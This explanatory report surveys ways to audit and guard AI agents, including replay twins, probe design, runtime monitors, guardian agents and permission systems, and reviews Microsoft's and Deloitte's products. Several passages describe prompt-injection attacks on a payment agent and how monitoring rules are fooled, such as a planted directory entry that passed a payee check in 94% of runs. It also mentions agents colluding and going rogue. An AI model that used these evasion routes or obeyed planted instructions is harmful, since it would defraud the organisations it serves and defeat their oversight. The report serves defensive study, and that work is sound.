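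Pang and colleagues also tested a repair. An agent process with no fallback for a budget timeout passed 71% of the critical checks, and a version that escalated the request to a person passed all of them. The test covered only four of the eight conditions their design requires for a release. None of the experiments followed an AI agent at work in a company, so they show only that the twin's parts work as designed on prepared material.

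### Where replays go wrong

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it picks each token from a range of likely ones. Pang and colleagues ran 50 travel cases 30 times each at a "temperature" of zero, a setting that makes the model favour its most likely token, and saw no variation. Outside models were less consistent. When the researchers called a DeepSeek model and a Kimi model five times on each of 100 cases, 93.2% of the DeepSeek outputs and 98.2% of the Kimi outputs matched the recorded label. In a smaller trial of 20 cases, the DeepSeek match rate was 82%. The providers imposed some of the sampling settings, so an auditor can't always switch the randomness off.

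A single replay proves little. If the agent pays the old account in a replay without the bank details, it might have done so on that run even with them. The auditor should repeat the replay both with and without the details. If the agent pays the new account in 19 of 20 runs with the details and in 1 of 20 without them, the details clearly matter. Counts of 12 and 9 would be inconclusive.

The model may also become unavailable. Providers retire old versions, and they may do so before a dispute over a payment is settled. Replaying the decision on a newer version shows only how the newer version behaves. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) recommends a registry that records which versions of the data, model, code and configuration belong together. An auditor can use the registry to tell that the replay uses a different model, but not to recover the original. A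 company that expects disputes should therefore ask its provider how long each version will remain available, or use a model it can store.

Part of a decision may still be repeatable when the model is no longer available. AgentBound, the system in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), checks each consequential action against policy before the action takes effect and produces a signed receipt. An outsider can later replay that check using the policy material the receipt refers to. If the policy is a fixed rule, the replay requires no language model. It would show whether the check on the 4,800-euro transfer gave the right result, but not why the agent proposed the transfer.

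Outside data also change when a supplier updates its website, a budget runs out, or an employee corrects the register. In the tests by Pang and colleagues, the three replay modes agreed as long as nothing had changed. Once the researchers altered the budget or supplier data, the reused response still contained the old data, while the read-only copy showed the current data. An auditor who confuses the two could blame the agent for ignoring a warning that didn't exist when it acted.

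Reused responses also don't cover requests that the agent makes only in the replay. In the original run, the bank answered a request to pay the new account. If the agent pays the old account in the replay, the record holds no answer to that request, so the auditor has to supply one through a stub. A bank's "accepted" is easy to imitate. But if the agent sensibly writes to the supplier for confirmation, the auditor has to invent the supplier's reply. From then on, the replay is a simulation, and its result depends on what the auditor assumes the supplier would have said.

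Finally, the twin can drift away from the agent if someone rewrites the agent's instructions, adds a tool or amends the payment policy and the twin keeps the old version. Pang and colleagues make freshness a condition of release and reopen the review when a policy or tool change invalidates an earlier result, although their demonstration didn't test freshness. Old records can have similar gaps. In the repeatability test, 12 of the 50 travel cases failed the check that every piece of knowledge had a version valid at the time. A company could measure its twin's fidelity with fairly little work by replaying a sample of recent decisions unchanged and tracking how often the results match. A falling match rate would be a reason to distrust the more elaborate tests.

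### Reproducing a decision and explaining it

A successful replay shows that the same conditions lead to the same decision. It doesn't show which conditions mattered, or that the decision was right, since a faulty agent can repeat its mistake exactly. Varying one condition helps identify a cause, but this method can mislead in a well-known way.

Suppose the auditor removes the bank details from the email but forgets to restore the old register entry. The agent finds the new account number in the register and pays it. The email led the agent to change the register in the first place, but the auditor could easily conclude from this replay that the email played no part. Either source is now enough to produce the payment, so removing only one changes nothing. The auditor has to look at the order of events, restore both sources to their earlier state, and then vary them separately and together.

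A clear result may show that this agent, with these tools and instructions, pays the new account if the email contains the new details, but it doesn't explain why the model relied on the email. The model may have given too much weight to the due date, or the company may have left the policy out of the agent's instructions. The auditor can test each explanation with further variations, but only if someone thinks of them and the twin represents the relevant condition. Pang and colleagues say that judgements about correctness, fairness and causality each need their own evidence.

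A test of dependence may be enough for the company, which can decide to block unconfirmed changes without knowing what happened inside the model. A court or insurer that has to divide the blame may want to know more, such as why the company's software let the agent edit the register at all.

### Situations missing from the logs

A twin that replays recorded decisions starts from situations that have already occurred. If the agent has never received two conflicting emails about the same account, the log has no such case to replay. An auditor could invent scenarios one at a time, but would have no systematic way to choose them.

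*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) treats this as a statistical problem. A company wants to know how well a new agent will perform before deploying it, but its logs come from an older version or from human staff, both of which behaved differently from the new agent. The new agent will often end up in situations that those logs barely cover, which the paper calls "audit blind spots". More logs from the same source don't help much, and if the old agent never took a certain action in a certain situation, its logs can't show what the result would have been.

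Their method, CAD, adds a limited number of test runs, or probes, and aims them at the blind spots. It measures the mismatch between the data and the new agent's behaviour like this:

Ψ = Σ d(s,a)² / q(s,a)

The sum runs over all pairs of a situation s and an action a. The term d is how often the new agent will produce that pair, and q is how often the pair occurs in the logs and probes combined. If d and q match for every pair, Ψ = 1. If the new agent will often do something that is rare in the data, q is tiny for that pair and Ψ becomes very large. Under certain assumptions, the upper bound on the squared error of the estimate is proportional to Ψ divided by the number of runs.

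Suppose a company has logged 100 invoices, 10 of which name a changed account. The old agent passed 9 of those 10 to staff and handled 1 itself, while the new agent will handle all 10. Ordinary invoices contribute 0.9²/0.9 = 0.9 to Ψ and changed accounts contribute 0.1²/0.01 = 1, so Ψ is 1.9. Logging another 100 invoices under the old agent would leave Ψ at 1.9. If the company instead runs 100 test invoices with the same mix and has the test agent handle every changed account, the share of invoices that name a changed account and are handled by an agent rises from 1 in 100 to 11 in 200, and Ψ drops to about 1.08.

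In this one-step example, the best probe is the new agent itself. In longer tasks, earlier actions determine which situations come up later, so CAD can choose actions that lead towards a rare situation, though only along routes that the environment allows. The experiments used three rounds of probes. After each round, CAD updates its estimate of how the environment responds and redesigns the next set of probes.

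Li and colleagues tested CAD in a small grid where the agent has to get around a wall, in a simulated moon landing, and in a driving simulator with recorded traffic from the robotaxi company Waymo. In the grid, the old agent mostly stayed on the left, while the new one went around the wall to a goal on the right. The table gives the typical error (the root of the mean squared error) for one setting of each test:

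| Test | Logged runs and probes | Logs only | Random probes | New agent as the probe | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid (true score 3.0) | 100 and 5 | 2.97 | 2.91 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Moon landing (true score about 14) | 1,000 and 50 | 11.0 | 12.7 | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| Driving | 1,000 and 50 | 0.038 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.011 |

Five well-chosen probes improved the estimate in the grid far more than 100 logged runs had. Random probes hardly helped there, and in the moon landing they did not improve accuracy. In the grid, CAD's advantage over running the new agent shrank with more probes and had almost vanished at 200. In the moon landing, with 2,000 logged runs, the advantage was larger at 200 probes, where CAD's error was 2.5 against 7.6 for running the new agent, than at 10 probes, where it was 8.9 against 10.5. In one driving setting, with 500 logged runs and 100 probes, running the new agent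 was slightly more accurate than CAD, but the difference was within the margin of error. In the moon landing, with 1,000 logged runs and 50 probes, CAD's error of 5.3 was still large relative to the true score of about 14.

None of these agents was a language model, and the method would be hard to apply to one in its current form because the auditor has to know the probability of every action the new agent might take. That is feasible for a lander with four engine commands, but a payment agent can write countless different emails. CAD also needs a numerical score for each outcome, and it estimates the average score. An agent that handles 9,999 invoices correctly and sends the ten-thousandth payment to a fraudster will still have an excellent average. Li and colleagues leave estimating rare bad outcomes to future work.

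A company that uses an audit twin to replay only logged decisions will learn most about the cases its agent already meets every day. An isolated twin would also be a sensible place to test cases the agent rarely or never meets, since its stubs can imitate a payment without making one.

### Twins that follow a running system

Two other designs are also called twins, but they try to influence a decision before it takes effect. The older is the "ethical digital twin", one of dozens of practices that Lu and colleagues collected from research papers and company websites for a catalogue that first appeared in 2022. It closely matches the RAI digital twin from CSIRO, where Lu and colleagues work. Developers use this simulation before release and can keep running it on live data afterwards, when it can send a warning before a harmful decision takes effect.

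The entry is a single paragraph and reports no measurements. It is best read as an early statement of the idea, written before companies had many language-model agents to monitor. Its examples are driving simulators, which carmakers use to explore the limits of autonomous vehicles. These simulators can use known physics to predict what a car will do next, but nothing comparable exists for predicting how a supplier will answer an email.

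The governance twin, by contrast, was designed for AI agents. Rohde traces it to a 2025 paper he wrote with Rick Doten and Noel Greis. In a later specification, Greis, Rohde and Doten describe a separate system that shares no code or memory with the agent. Each channel carries data in only one direction. Observations go from the agent to the governance system, and guidance goes into the agent's context, the text the model reads before it chooses its next step.

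Components called sentinels watch the agent from outside, compare its actions with a baseline and package any deviation as evidence. A council of several agents looks for patterns in the evidence and votes on a response. A historian component keeps the evidence and past decisions so that the council can look up precedents and auditors can trace what happened. Hash chains and related methods make tampering with these records detectable.

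For the 4,800-euro payment, a sentinel might notice that the agent was about to pay an account it had never used before. The council could then advise the agent to confirm the change with the supplier first. The agent would read this advice alongside the email that asks for payment to the new account, and it could still order the transfer, because the advice does not control what it executes. The designers chose this approach so that the governance system never becomes a bottleneck, but it means that a badly misled agent may ignore the advice.

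Rohde argues that a system outside the agent's own context has a better chance of spotting manipulation that builds up over several steps. This is plausible but untested. He calls his account of the governance twin conceptual, and the abstract of the specification describes components without reporting any trial of them. Rohde, Doten and Greis claimed earlier that the design offers oversight at machine speed "without performance penalties", but their abstract reports no measurements either. Rohde draws his evidence from political history, including the collapse of Qing China and the Weimar Republic, and reads constitutions as governance twins for states. These cases may suggest what to build, but it would take a trial on running agents to establish how many bad payments the guidance would prevent.

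## How a guardian agent judges and stops an action

The governance twin can only advise the payment agent. To stop the 4,800-euro transfer, a guardian agent has to hold the order until it reaches a verdict. The three roles Gartner describes differ mainly in whether the guardian can hold an order or only report.

### Reviewers, monitors and protectors

Gartner sorts guardian agents by use. Reviewers check AI-generated content for accuracy and acceptable use. Monitors track actions so that a person or another AI system can follow up. Protectors adjust or block actions and permissions while the worker agent is running. Applied to the payment agent, the roles look like this:

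| Role | What it receives | What it returns | In the payment example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A piece of output, such as a draft | A judgement of the content | "The reply to the supplier states the wrong due date" |
| Monitor | A stream of actions, or the trace | A record or an alert | "The agent changed an account number and then paid it" |
| Protector | An action that is about to happen or under way | Permission, a change or a block | The transfer waits |

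Only the protector has to sit between the agent and the bank. A monitor can work from a copy of the trace, so it is easier to install, and payments continue if it crashes. However, its alert may arrive after the money has left. A reviewer can hold back a bad email, but it may miss a bad transfer if the accompanying email is accurate and polite.

One guardian agent product can fill several roles. Deloitte's guide to guardian agents, *Taking a first step*, says a designer should decide which output the guardian supervises, which criteria it applies, and how its response should depend on the severity of a problem. According to The Hacker News (2026), Gartner's first market guide to these products lists inspection and enforcement during operation as one of three mandatory areas, so a product that only monitors would presumably fall short.

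### From event to verdict

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, give a short algorithm for a runtime monitor, a program that checks an agent against stated rules while it works. The monitor repeats four steps:

1. Observe the agent's next event and add it to the trace.
2. Evaluate every rule against the trace so far.
3. If the agent has violated a rule, pause it, roll the action back or escalate to a person, and record the violation.
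4. If the result for a rule is inconclusive, add one to that rule's "watchdog" counter.

An inconclusive result means that the trace doesn't yet show whether the agent has followed or broken the rule. The paper's example is a US banking rule that requires the agent to eventually file a report on any transaction over $10,000. Just after a $12,000 deposit, the trace contains no report, but the agent may still file one. Because "eventually" has no deadline, the monitor can never declare a violation. The counter would keep rising, and the algorithm doesn't specify what count should trigger a response. It would be better for a company to write a deadline into the rule.

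The company's rule on changed bank details avoids this problem because it requires the supplier's confirmation before the transfer. When the agent orders the transfer, the record either contains that confirmation or it doesn't. If the guardian can't tell, for example because the confirmation system is offline, a counter wouldn't help because the money would leave in the meantime. The guardian should hold an irreversible action when the result of its check is inconclusive.

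Tuan and Sanyal's experiments concern test scenarios for agents that have not yet been deployed, so they don't measure how well this monitor works. The algorithm doesn't specify whether the monitor observes an event before or after it takes effect. A protector has to observe the event before it takes effect, which makes the loop somewhat longer.

The check starts when the worker agent proposes a tool call and the surrounding software holds it. The call contains only an amount, an account number and a payee, so the guardian gathers context, such as the agent's goal, earlier steps in the trace, the register entry and the relevant policy. Designers choose how far back it looks. The guardian in *ORBIT* (2026), for instance, reads an agent's whole message history and returns a suspicion score, which the system compares with a threshold.

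More context can also mislead the guardian. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) separates information that may inform a decision from information that can authorise an action. The supplier's email is evidence that somebody wants the money sent elsewhere, but it can't authorise the transfer, even if it contains the sentence "your finance director has approved this". The guardian therefore needs to know the source of each piece of context as well as its content.

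Next, the guardian applies the policy to the action and gives a verdict. *Agentao* (2026), a design for the software that runs an agent, has three possible verdicts: allow, deny, or prompt a person. It applies some absolute prohibitions before the ordinary rules, so a broadly worded permission can't override them.

A guardian can allow an action, block it, or change it, for example by removing an attachment from an email. Redirecting the payment to the old account would be unwise, because the supplier may really have closed it. Pausing the transfer and asking a person allows for the account being either open or closed.

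After blocking a call, the guardian has to decide what to tell the worker agent. *MENTOR* (2026) returns the rule that the call violated and suggests a different call. This helps an agent that made an honest mistake, but it could also help a misled agent get around the rule. The guardian therefore has to remember the blocked call when it judges the next one, in case the payment agent has edited the register in between.

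An approval can also expire while an action is waiting. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) gives the example of an agent responding to a computer incident, where the monitor blocks a destructive repair if the approval is missing or stale. The payment needs the same check just before release, because the supplier might withdraw its confirmation while the transfer is queued.

Finally, the designer has to decide what happens if the guardian stops working. The Open Agent Passport, a specification presented in *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026), denies the tool call by default, which engineers call failing closed. This is the right default for payments, though a broken guardian will then stop every invoice.

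### What fixed rules can catch

The policy check in this loop can be a fixed rule, a language model's judgement, or both. A fixed rule is fast and takes little compute, and an auditor can read it. But whether an action is acceptable can depend on its context, as with the deleted branches.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs in which an agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and makes a bank transfer. In the proper run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the past transactions, while in the other it goes to an account that appears only in the text of an email. Someone who saw only the last call, the transfer itself, couldn't tell which run was proper.

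The researchers tested rules on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which some of the text an agent reads contains planted instructions. On its banking tasks, a rule that flagged any transfer without earlier approval caught 79.2% of the successful attacks. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rule flagged every transfer, including those in 44.0% of the harmless runs. A second rule flagged only transfers to payees that hadn't appeared in earlier account data. It caught 70.0% of the successful attacks and flagged 24.0% of the harmless runs.

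Those last figures come from only 25 harmless banking runs and represent a drop from 11 false alarms to 6. The narrower rule also helped on a larger set of 700 harmless banking runs by various models, where it removed 75 false alarms. It added none, because it is a stricter version of the same rule.

A rule that checks history can also be fooled by false entries in it. When the researchers added one line that presented the attacker's account as a directory entry, the narrower rule accepted the account in 94% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. They then changed the rule to trust an account number only if it came from a lookup the agent had actually made. After that, the added line no longer fooled the rule, and detection and false alarms did not change.

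This repair wouldn't be enough for the payment agent, because that agent can edit the register. It could enter the new account number, look it up, and get a genuine answer containing that number. Kekatos and colleagues propose two further conditions that would help: a trusted payee must predate the session, and any new payee requires explicit confirmation. They couldn't test either condition because the recordings lack the necessary fields.

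Other harms don't have a recognisable sequence of actions. On 571 records from another benchmark, R-Judge, five general rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, which is little better than flagging at random. Most of the unsafe cases depended on what the text meant, such as bad advice or a leak of private information. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Component Testing* that goals such as "use tools safely" or "escalate appropriately" can't be written out completely as rules, because they are partial specifications that depend on context.

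### Adding a language model as judge

A language model can read the email, the invoice and the policy together and assess whether the transfer makes sense. But it is slower and more expensive than a rule, its verdict may vary, and the text in the trace that misled the worker agent can mislead it too.

One way to combine rules and models is to apply fixed rules to explicitly restricted actions and give ambiguous ones to a model, as *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* does (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026). The paper's example, an email agent, shows how easily a designer can use a model where a rule would do. A language model checks whether the condition "after email is generated" holds by finding the matching entry in the log. Ordinary software could have found the same entry faster and more reliably.

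*MENTOR* uses the model to turn the task description and tool results into structured events, and a fixed program then gives the verdict. For the payment, the model might read the email and record "supplier asks for new account", and the program would apply the rule on changed bank details. The same events always lead to the same verdict, which makes the decision easy to audit. But if the model misses the request in the email, the program will approve the transfer.

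### Cheap rules first, then a model

The opposite arrangement uses rules to select actions for closer review and a model to judge them. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, measured how much this saves and how much it misses.

The first stage checks each action against fixed rules. Some rules apply to a single action, such as a shell command that contains certain words. Others detect a sequence, such as sensitive data entering the agent's context and then a message leaving the system. If no rule fires, the action goes ahead without further inspection.

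If a rule fires, the system holds the action while a language model examines it. The model receives the task, the rules that fired and the agent's most recent records, including its reasoning and messages from other agents. It labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious and cites the records that support its verdict. The system flags the agent after one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones, then blocks the action, shuts the agent down and keeps the explanation as an incident report.

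People don't write the gate rules in this design. A second language model revises both the rules and the auditor's instructions after seeing examples of missed attacks and false alarms. The researchers keep a revision only if it raises this score:

J = detection rate − false alarm rate − 0.1 × C/C₀

C is the number of tokens the audit uses per run, and C₀ is the number it used before any revision. The score gives equal weight to a percentage point of detection and a percentage point of false alarms. A company whose agents nearly always behave properly would probably want to weight false alarms more heavily, since they would affect far more of its runs.

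Zhang and colleagues used recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of office tasks. They kept the 303 runs on which two separate safety labels agreed and reserved 149 of them, 81 unsafe and 68 safe, for the final test. They did not use the test tasks to tune the rules.

| Arrangement | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Model checks per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model checks every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
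| Gate before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate cut token use by 69%. It caught 59 of the 81 unsafe runs, compared with 66 in the full audit, where the model checked every action, and it reduced false alarms from 8 to 4. The untuned gate sent nearly as many actions to the model as the full audit did but caught fewer than half as many unsafe runs. The wording of the auditor's instructions therefore seems to matter a great deal, perhaps more than how often the auditor runs.

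The tuned gate missed ten unsafe runs that the full audit caught. In five of them, no rule selected the decisive action for the model to inspect. Two of these actions were browser clicks that the benchmark had recorded by element number, so the rules couldn't detect what the agent had clicked. Better rules would fix only these five misses, because in the other five the model inspected the relevant actions but its verdicts were too mild to flag the run.

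The detection figures are inflated because the researchers counted every refusal as a detection. The auditing model's provider refused some requests, apparently because the traces contained harmful material. In one case, the word "silently" in the agent's task was enough to trigger a refusal. Of the tuned gate's 59 detections, 14 were based only on a refusal. Without refusals, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6% for the tuned gate and 64.2% for the full audit. Blocking the action after a refusal is still sensible, but the person reviewing it gets no explanation.

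The false alarm rate is also uncertain. The tuned system flagged 24.2% of the 33 safe runs in a separate validation set, about four times the rate in the final test. Some of those runs repeatedly drew "suspicious" verdicts, which add up over a long task. A company would need to measure the rate on its own agents before letting the system shut them down.

Zhang and colleagues also built two simulated systems with several agents each. In both, the audit flagged all ten attacks and none of the ten harmless runs, with or without the gate, and the gate cut token use by more than 80%. These were easy conditions, since the researchers have yet to add harmless runs with legitimate sensitive operations, which a payment agent performs routinely.

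All these results come from replayed traces, so they don't show how a live agent would react to a block. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 5.5, was also much newer than the benchmark agents it judged, which ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. A company may not have that advantage if its guardian and worker agents use models of the same generation.

### Checking before or after the action

The gate reduces cost, but a company still has to decide which checks the agent must wait for. An inline check finishes before the action takes effect, while an after-the-fact check examines the trace afterward. Results from Kekatos and colleagues roughly indicate how much waiting helps. Across all AgentDojo task types, their general rules fired during 1,354 successful attacks. In 342 of these, about a quarter, the first warning came only at the final harmful call, which an inline check could still have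 stopped but an after-the-fact check would have caught too late.

How strictly to control an action depends mainly on whether it can be undone. In the Help Net Security interview *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf recommends letting approved read-only queries run automatically, checking reversible changes more tightly, and requiring human approval for irreversible ones. Assaraf, who runs Coralogix, a company that sells monitoring software, says that requiring approval for every action on live systems made agents nearly useless during incidents.

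To illustrate how much this sorting matters, suppose an agent takes 200 steps, of which 160 only read data, 32 make reversible changes and 8 are irreversible. Suppose also that a rule takes 0.05 seconds to check a step, a language model takes 3 seconds, and a person takes 20 minutes to answer a question.

| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Time the agent spends waiting |
|---|---|
| Rules check all 200 steps inline | 10 seconds |
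| Model checks all 200 steps inline | 10 minutes |
| Rules check all steps inline; model checks the 8 irreversible ones inline and the 32 reversible ones afterwards | 34 seconds |
| The same, and one action goes to a person | About 21 minutes |

The figure for rules is realistic, since Uchibeke measured a median of 53 milliseconds per decision for the Open Agent Passport. Asking a person one question (the last row) takes longer than all the automatic checks together, so the delay depends largely on how often the guardian escalates.

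False alarms add up in the same way. If the model wrongly stops 1% of acceptable actions, a task with 200 inline model checks will have two wrongful stops on average. With 8 inline checks per task, there will be one wrongful stop about every 12 tasks.

A reversible action can also become irreversible. The payment agent's change to the register is easy to undo, so a model could check it while the agent continues with other work. But once a transfer has used the new number, correcting the register won't bring the money back, so the check has to finish before any payment to that supplier. Reading data can also cause harm later, when an agent puts confidential data it has read into an outgoing email. Zhang and colleagues therefore use rules that cover sequences of actions.

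### A verdict on the supplier payment

Suppose the company gives its payment agent a guardian with two fixed rules. One selects any change to bank details in the register. The other holds any transfer whose destination account differs from the one in the register when the task began, unless the record contains a confirmation for that exact destination account.

The agent reads the email and proposes to replace the old account number in the register. Under the first rule, the guardian allows the edit provisionally because staff can reverse it. The agent then orders a transfer of 4,800 euros to the new account. Under the second rule, the guardian compares the new account number with the one it saved at the start of the task, so the edit to the register doesn't affect the check. It finds no confirmation of the change and holds the transfer.

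A language model now reads the relevant history and finds the new account number only in the email and in the agent's own edit. This doesn't prove fraud, since suppliers do change banks, so the model's verdict is to pause the payment and check with the accounts staff whether the supplier has moved to this account. It includes the supplier's telephone number from the company's files, because a number in the email might belong to whoever wrote it.

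If the supplier confirms the change, the employee records the account, the amount, the time and the phone number they called. The guardian checks that the waiting order still matches that record and releases the money. If the supplier knows nothing about a new account, the guardian cancels the transfer, restores the old register entry and reports the email. If nobody answers, the invoice goes unpaid that day, because a late payment may annoy the supplier but costs much less than sending 4,800 euros to a thief.

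The fixed rule would have held the payment even without a model, but the employee would have received only an alert about an unknown account. The model found where the number came from and turned the alert into a question someone could answer with one phone call.

### Would strict permissions be safer?

A company may reasonably ask why it needs a judge if a fixed rule can stop the payment. It could forbid the agent to edit the register and let it pay only registered accounts. The agent then could not send money to the new account, whatever an email said and however persuasive its own reasons were. In Assaraf's words, a system prompt "can describe a boundary. It cannot enforce one." A language model that judges actions has some of the same weakness, since an attacker may be able to persuade it to allow an action it should block.

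Uchibeke, whose company builds the Open Agent Passport, tested it in a public contest with a $5,000 bounty. The system checks each tool call against a signed list of what the agent may do, without using a model. Attackers manipulated the agent successfully in 74.6% of attempts under a permissive policy, but in none of 879 attempts under a restrictive one. This result reflects the policy more than the software, because an attack can't succeed if it requires an action that the policy always denies. Even so, no judging model could offer the same certainty that a forbidden action will be blocked.

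Harmful actions are harder to stop when the rules permit them. Uchibeke's sample passport allows payments of up to $5,000, and a similar limit in euros would let the 4,800-euro transfer through. Restricting the agent to registered accounts would stop that transfer, but not a second payment of an old invoice or full payment for a delivery that arrived half empty, because both go to the right supplier from an agent authorised to pay it. Uchibeke acknowledges that the system doesn't protect against actions within the authorised scope that have unintended effects. Extra rules could catch the duplicate invoice, but the half-empty delivery may be mentioned only in an email from the warehouse, which a person or another system would have to read.

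*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that combines judgement with a firm limit. The system derives a short-lived certificate from the user's request. This certificate can narrow the agent's standing permissions but never widen them. If a user asks for a new entry of 23.50, the system rejects a call that enters 2,350, even though the agent has permission to create entries. Emails and attachments can't contribute to the certificate. When a request is unclear, the system denies it, asks for clarification or sends it to review.

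In 306 trials with language models on invented tasks, the combined system completed no unsafe action. It accepted some unsafe proposals as drafts, at rates from 9% to 27%, and removing them substantially reduced the amount of useful work done. When the certificate was too broad, the firm permissions still held, but the certificate failed to limit the agent to what the user had asked.

A guardian for the payment agent could follow the same principle. The company would cap the amount the agent can send and remove its right to edit bank details, since an employee has to confirm each change anyway. The guardian would judge payments within those limits, and could hold one but not approve anything outside them. If someone deceived the guardian, the worst result would be a payment the agent already had permission to make.

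## What companies have put into use

The guardian that held the 4,800-euro transfer had two rules, both written for one agent with one job. A company that sells guardian agents has to cover many agents it didn't build, doing work it can't predict. Microsoft announced a product of this kind, Guardian Agents, in October 2026.

### Microsoft's Guardian Agents

Microsoft's Guardian Agents belong to Project Perception, a system of security agents that the company introduced in July 2026 to defend against outside attackers. UA.News' *Microsoft unveils Guardian Agents to monitor AI agents* describes the system's three original teams. Red agents attack a customer's systems, blue agents detect the attacks and assess the weaknesses, and green agents remove those weaknesses.

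On 19 October Microsoft extended the system to AI agents that its customers run themselves. Hayete Gallot, who heads Microsoft's security business, calls such an agent an "agentic insider" because it already has access to company systems. She argues that models are built to pursue results and will sometimes reach a goal in ways nobody intended, including by colluding with other agents (Riley, 2026, *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents*).

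Microsoft's tools must detect an agent before they can monitor it, and they can now detect 60 types on employees' machines, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Microsoft is also extending its identity system to cover these agents. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* (2026) explains that a separate identity lets a company distinguish a person's actions from those an agent takes on that person's behalf. This would help attribute actions in the payment example, where the agent and the accounts staff might share a bank login.

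Each agent then gets a risk score, which Microsoft calls Dynamic Agent Risk. The score combines signals from identity systems, data, devices, networks, cloud services and the agent's own activity. It reflects what the agent can reach, how much harm it could do, and whether its actions are drifting from what the user or the company intended. When the score changes as the agent works, the Guardian Agents investigate. According to Riley, they can then recommend containment or apply it on their own.

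The system can restrict an agent to different degrees. It might first stop the agent from changing anything but still let it read. It can also narrow the data the agent can reach, restrict its network connections, end its access early, or hold an action until a person approves it. At the highest risk levels, it isolates the agent's software or stops it. Help Net Security gives the example of an expense agent that reads suspicious instructions and then tries to do something outside its job. The system could stop it from approving expenses but let it keep reviewing them.

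False alarms are less disruptive when an agent's access can be restricted in steps. If the only option were to shut the payment agent down, one false alarm would stop every invoice. If the agent were limited to read access instead, it could still match invoices to orders while staff made the transfers.

The design suits the expense agent better than the payment agent. An unrelated action stands out in a score based partly on drift from the task. But the payment agent would be doing its job by paying a real invoice from a known supplier, so the score might hardly change. Tighter permissions wouldn't necessarily help either. Microsoft's Dynamic Permissions give an agent only the authority a task needs, and never more than its user has, but this task needs the authority to make payments. The company would still have to write its own rule requiring a person to confirm any change of bank details.

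Microsoft largely lets customers set the policy for which agent actions go to a person. Higher-impact actions can require verified human approval, and people keep control of the policies and approval rules. In the preview of Perception, according to the United Nations University, users could review an agent's reasoning, approve or reject its recommendation, suggest an alternative, or stop the session.

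Microsoft seems to have loosened its position on human involvement over time. In a July analyst's note, *Microsoft's Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert*, Montenegro (2026) observed that Project Perception's value lay in autonomous action, where Microsoft still kept a person involved. By October, the Guardian Agents could apply some containment without human approval.

Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report calls overreliance on human review "a systemic risk", because the system that decides whether to ask a person is often the one an attacker is targeting, according to Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human*. A risk score computed outside the worker agent partly addresses this, since the agent no longer decides alone whether to ask. But if the score stays low and no approval rule applies, no person is asked.

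### What customers could use by November 2026

Microsoft released the pieces at different times. According to *Microsoft’s Latest Security Play* (Foley, 2026), Perception's preview began on 3 August and was limited to business customers already testing MDASH, another Microsoft agent system. Microsoft's 19 October announcement, *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026), tied the new controls to Perception and to Microsoft 365 E7, a business subscription.

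At its Ignite conference on 17 November, Microsoft (2026) renamed the system Microsoft Perception and announced its general availability. In a second post that day, on the agent management platform Agent 365, Microsoft (2026) moved Dynamic Agent Risk, the score whose changes trigger the Guardian Agents, only into preview. Customers could therefore buy Perception in November, but supervision of their own agents still relied on a component in preview, so it would be premature to count the Guardian Agents as a finished product.

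Microsoft's published figures don't measure how well the Guardian Agents work. Organisations registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 between May and November, but registering an agent doesn't mean that a guardian is judging its actions. For agents on supported platforms, customers get a useful record of what each agent was asked to do, what it did, which tools and other agents it called, and whether it succeeded.

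Microsoft also reports that another part of Perception, the Triage Agent, can reach a verdict on about 80% of the alerts in a typical queue in Defender, its security product. The share it gets right could be quite different. The alerts concern security threats in general rather than misbehaving AI agents.

The Digital Defense Report breaks down the attacks that Microsoft observed on AI workloads in its cloud over 90 days. Malicious links that passed through the output of models and tools made up 52%, attempts to get around a model's safety rules 16%, and abuse of tools and agents 12%. A customer could use these shares to decide what to defend against first, but not to calculate a detection rate, because the total leaves out any attacks Microsoft missed.

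The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises* describes the Guardian Agents as able to watch and moderate "every action of every agent". Microsoft draws on several layers, much as Toyoda and colleagues recommend. However, only a test like theirs, with a separate sensor recording what the agent did, could show which actions all of those layers miss. The United Nations University similarly says of the preview that the controls described in the documentation still needed testing under real conditions.

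### Deloitte's loan-operations case

A guardian that covers a single business process can apply much more specific checks. The consulting firm Deloitte claims to have tested guardian agents in real lending operations. It placed monitors, reviewers and protectors throughout the workflow, from interpreting a request to the final compliance check.

Suppose a borrower emails to ask how much she must pay to clear her loan at the end of the month. The worker agents identify the request, look up the payoff amount, summarise her email and draft a reply. A reviewer could check the amount in the draft against the lender's data, to catch an invented figure, and confirm that the reply covers everything she asked. A protector could hold the reply if it breaks one of the lender's compliance rules. In Deloitte's design, the response depends on severity and business impact, so an awkward summary might go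 back for redrafting while a wrong payoff amount goes to a member of staff.

The borrower's request is a made-up example, but the three kinds of check (for hallucination, completeness and compliance) are Deloitte's. They are easier to apply than a general test for drift because a guardian can look up the correct payoff amount in the lender's records.

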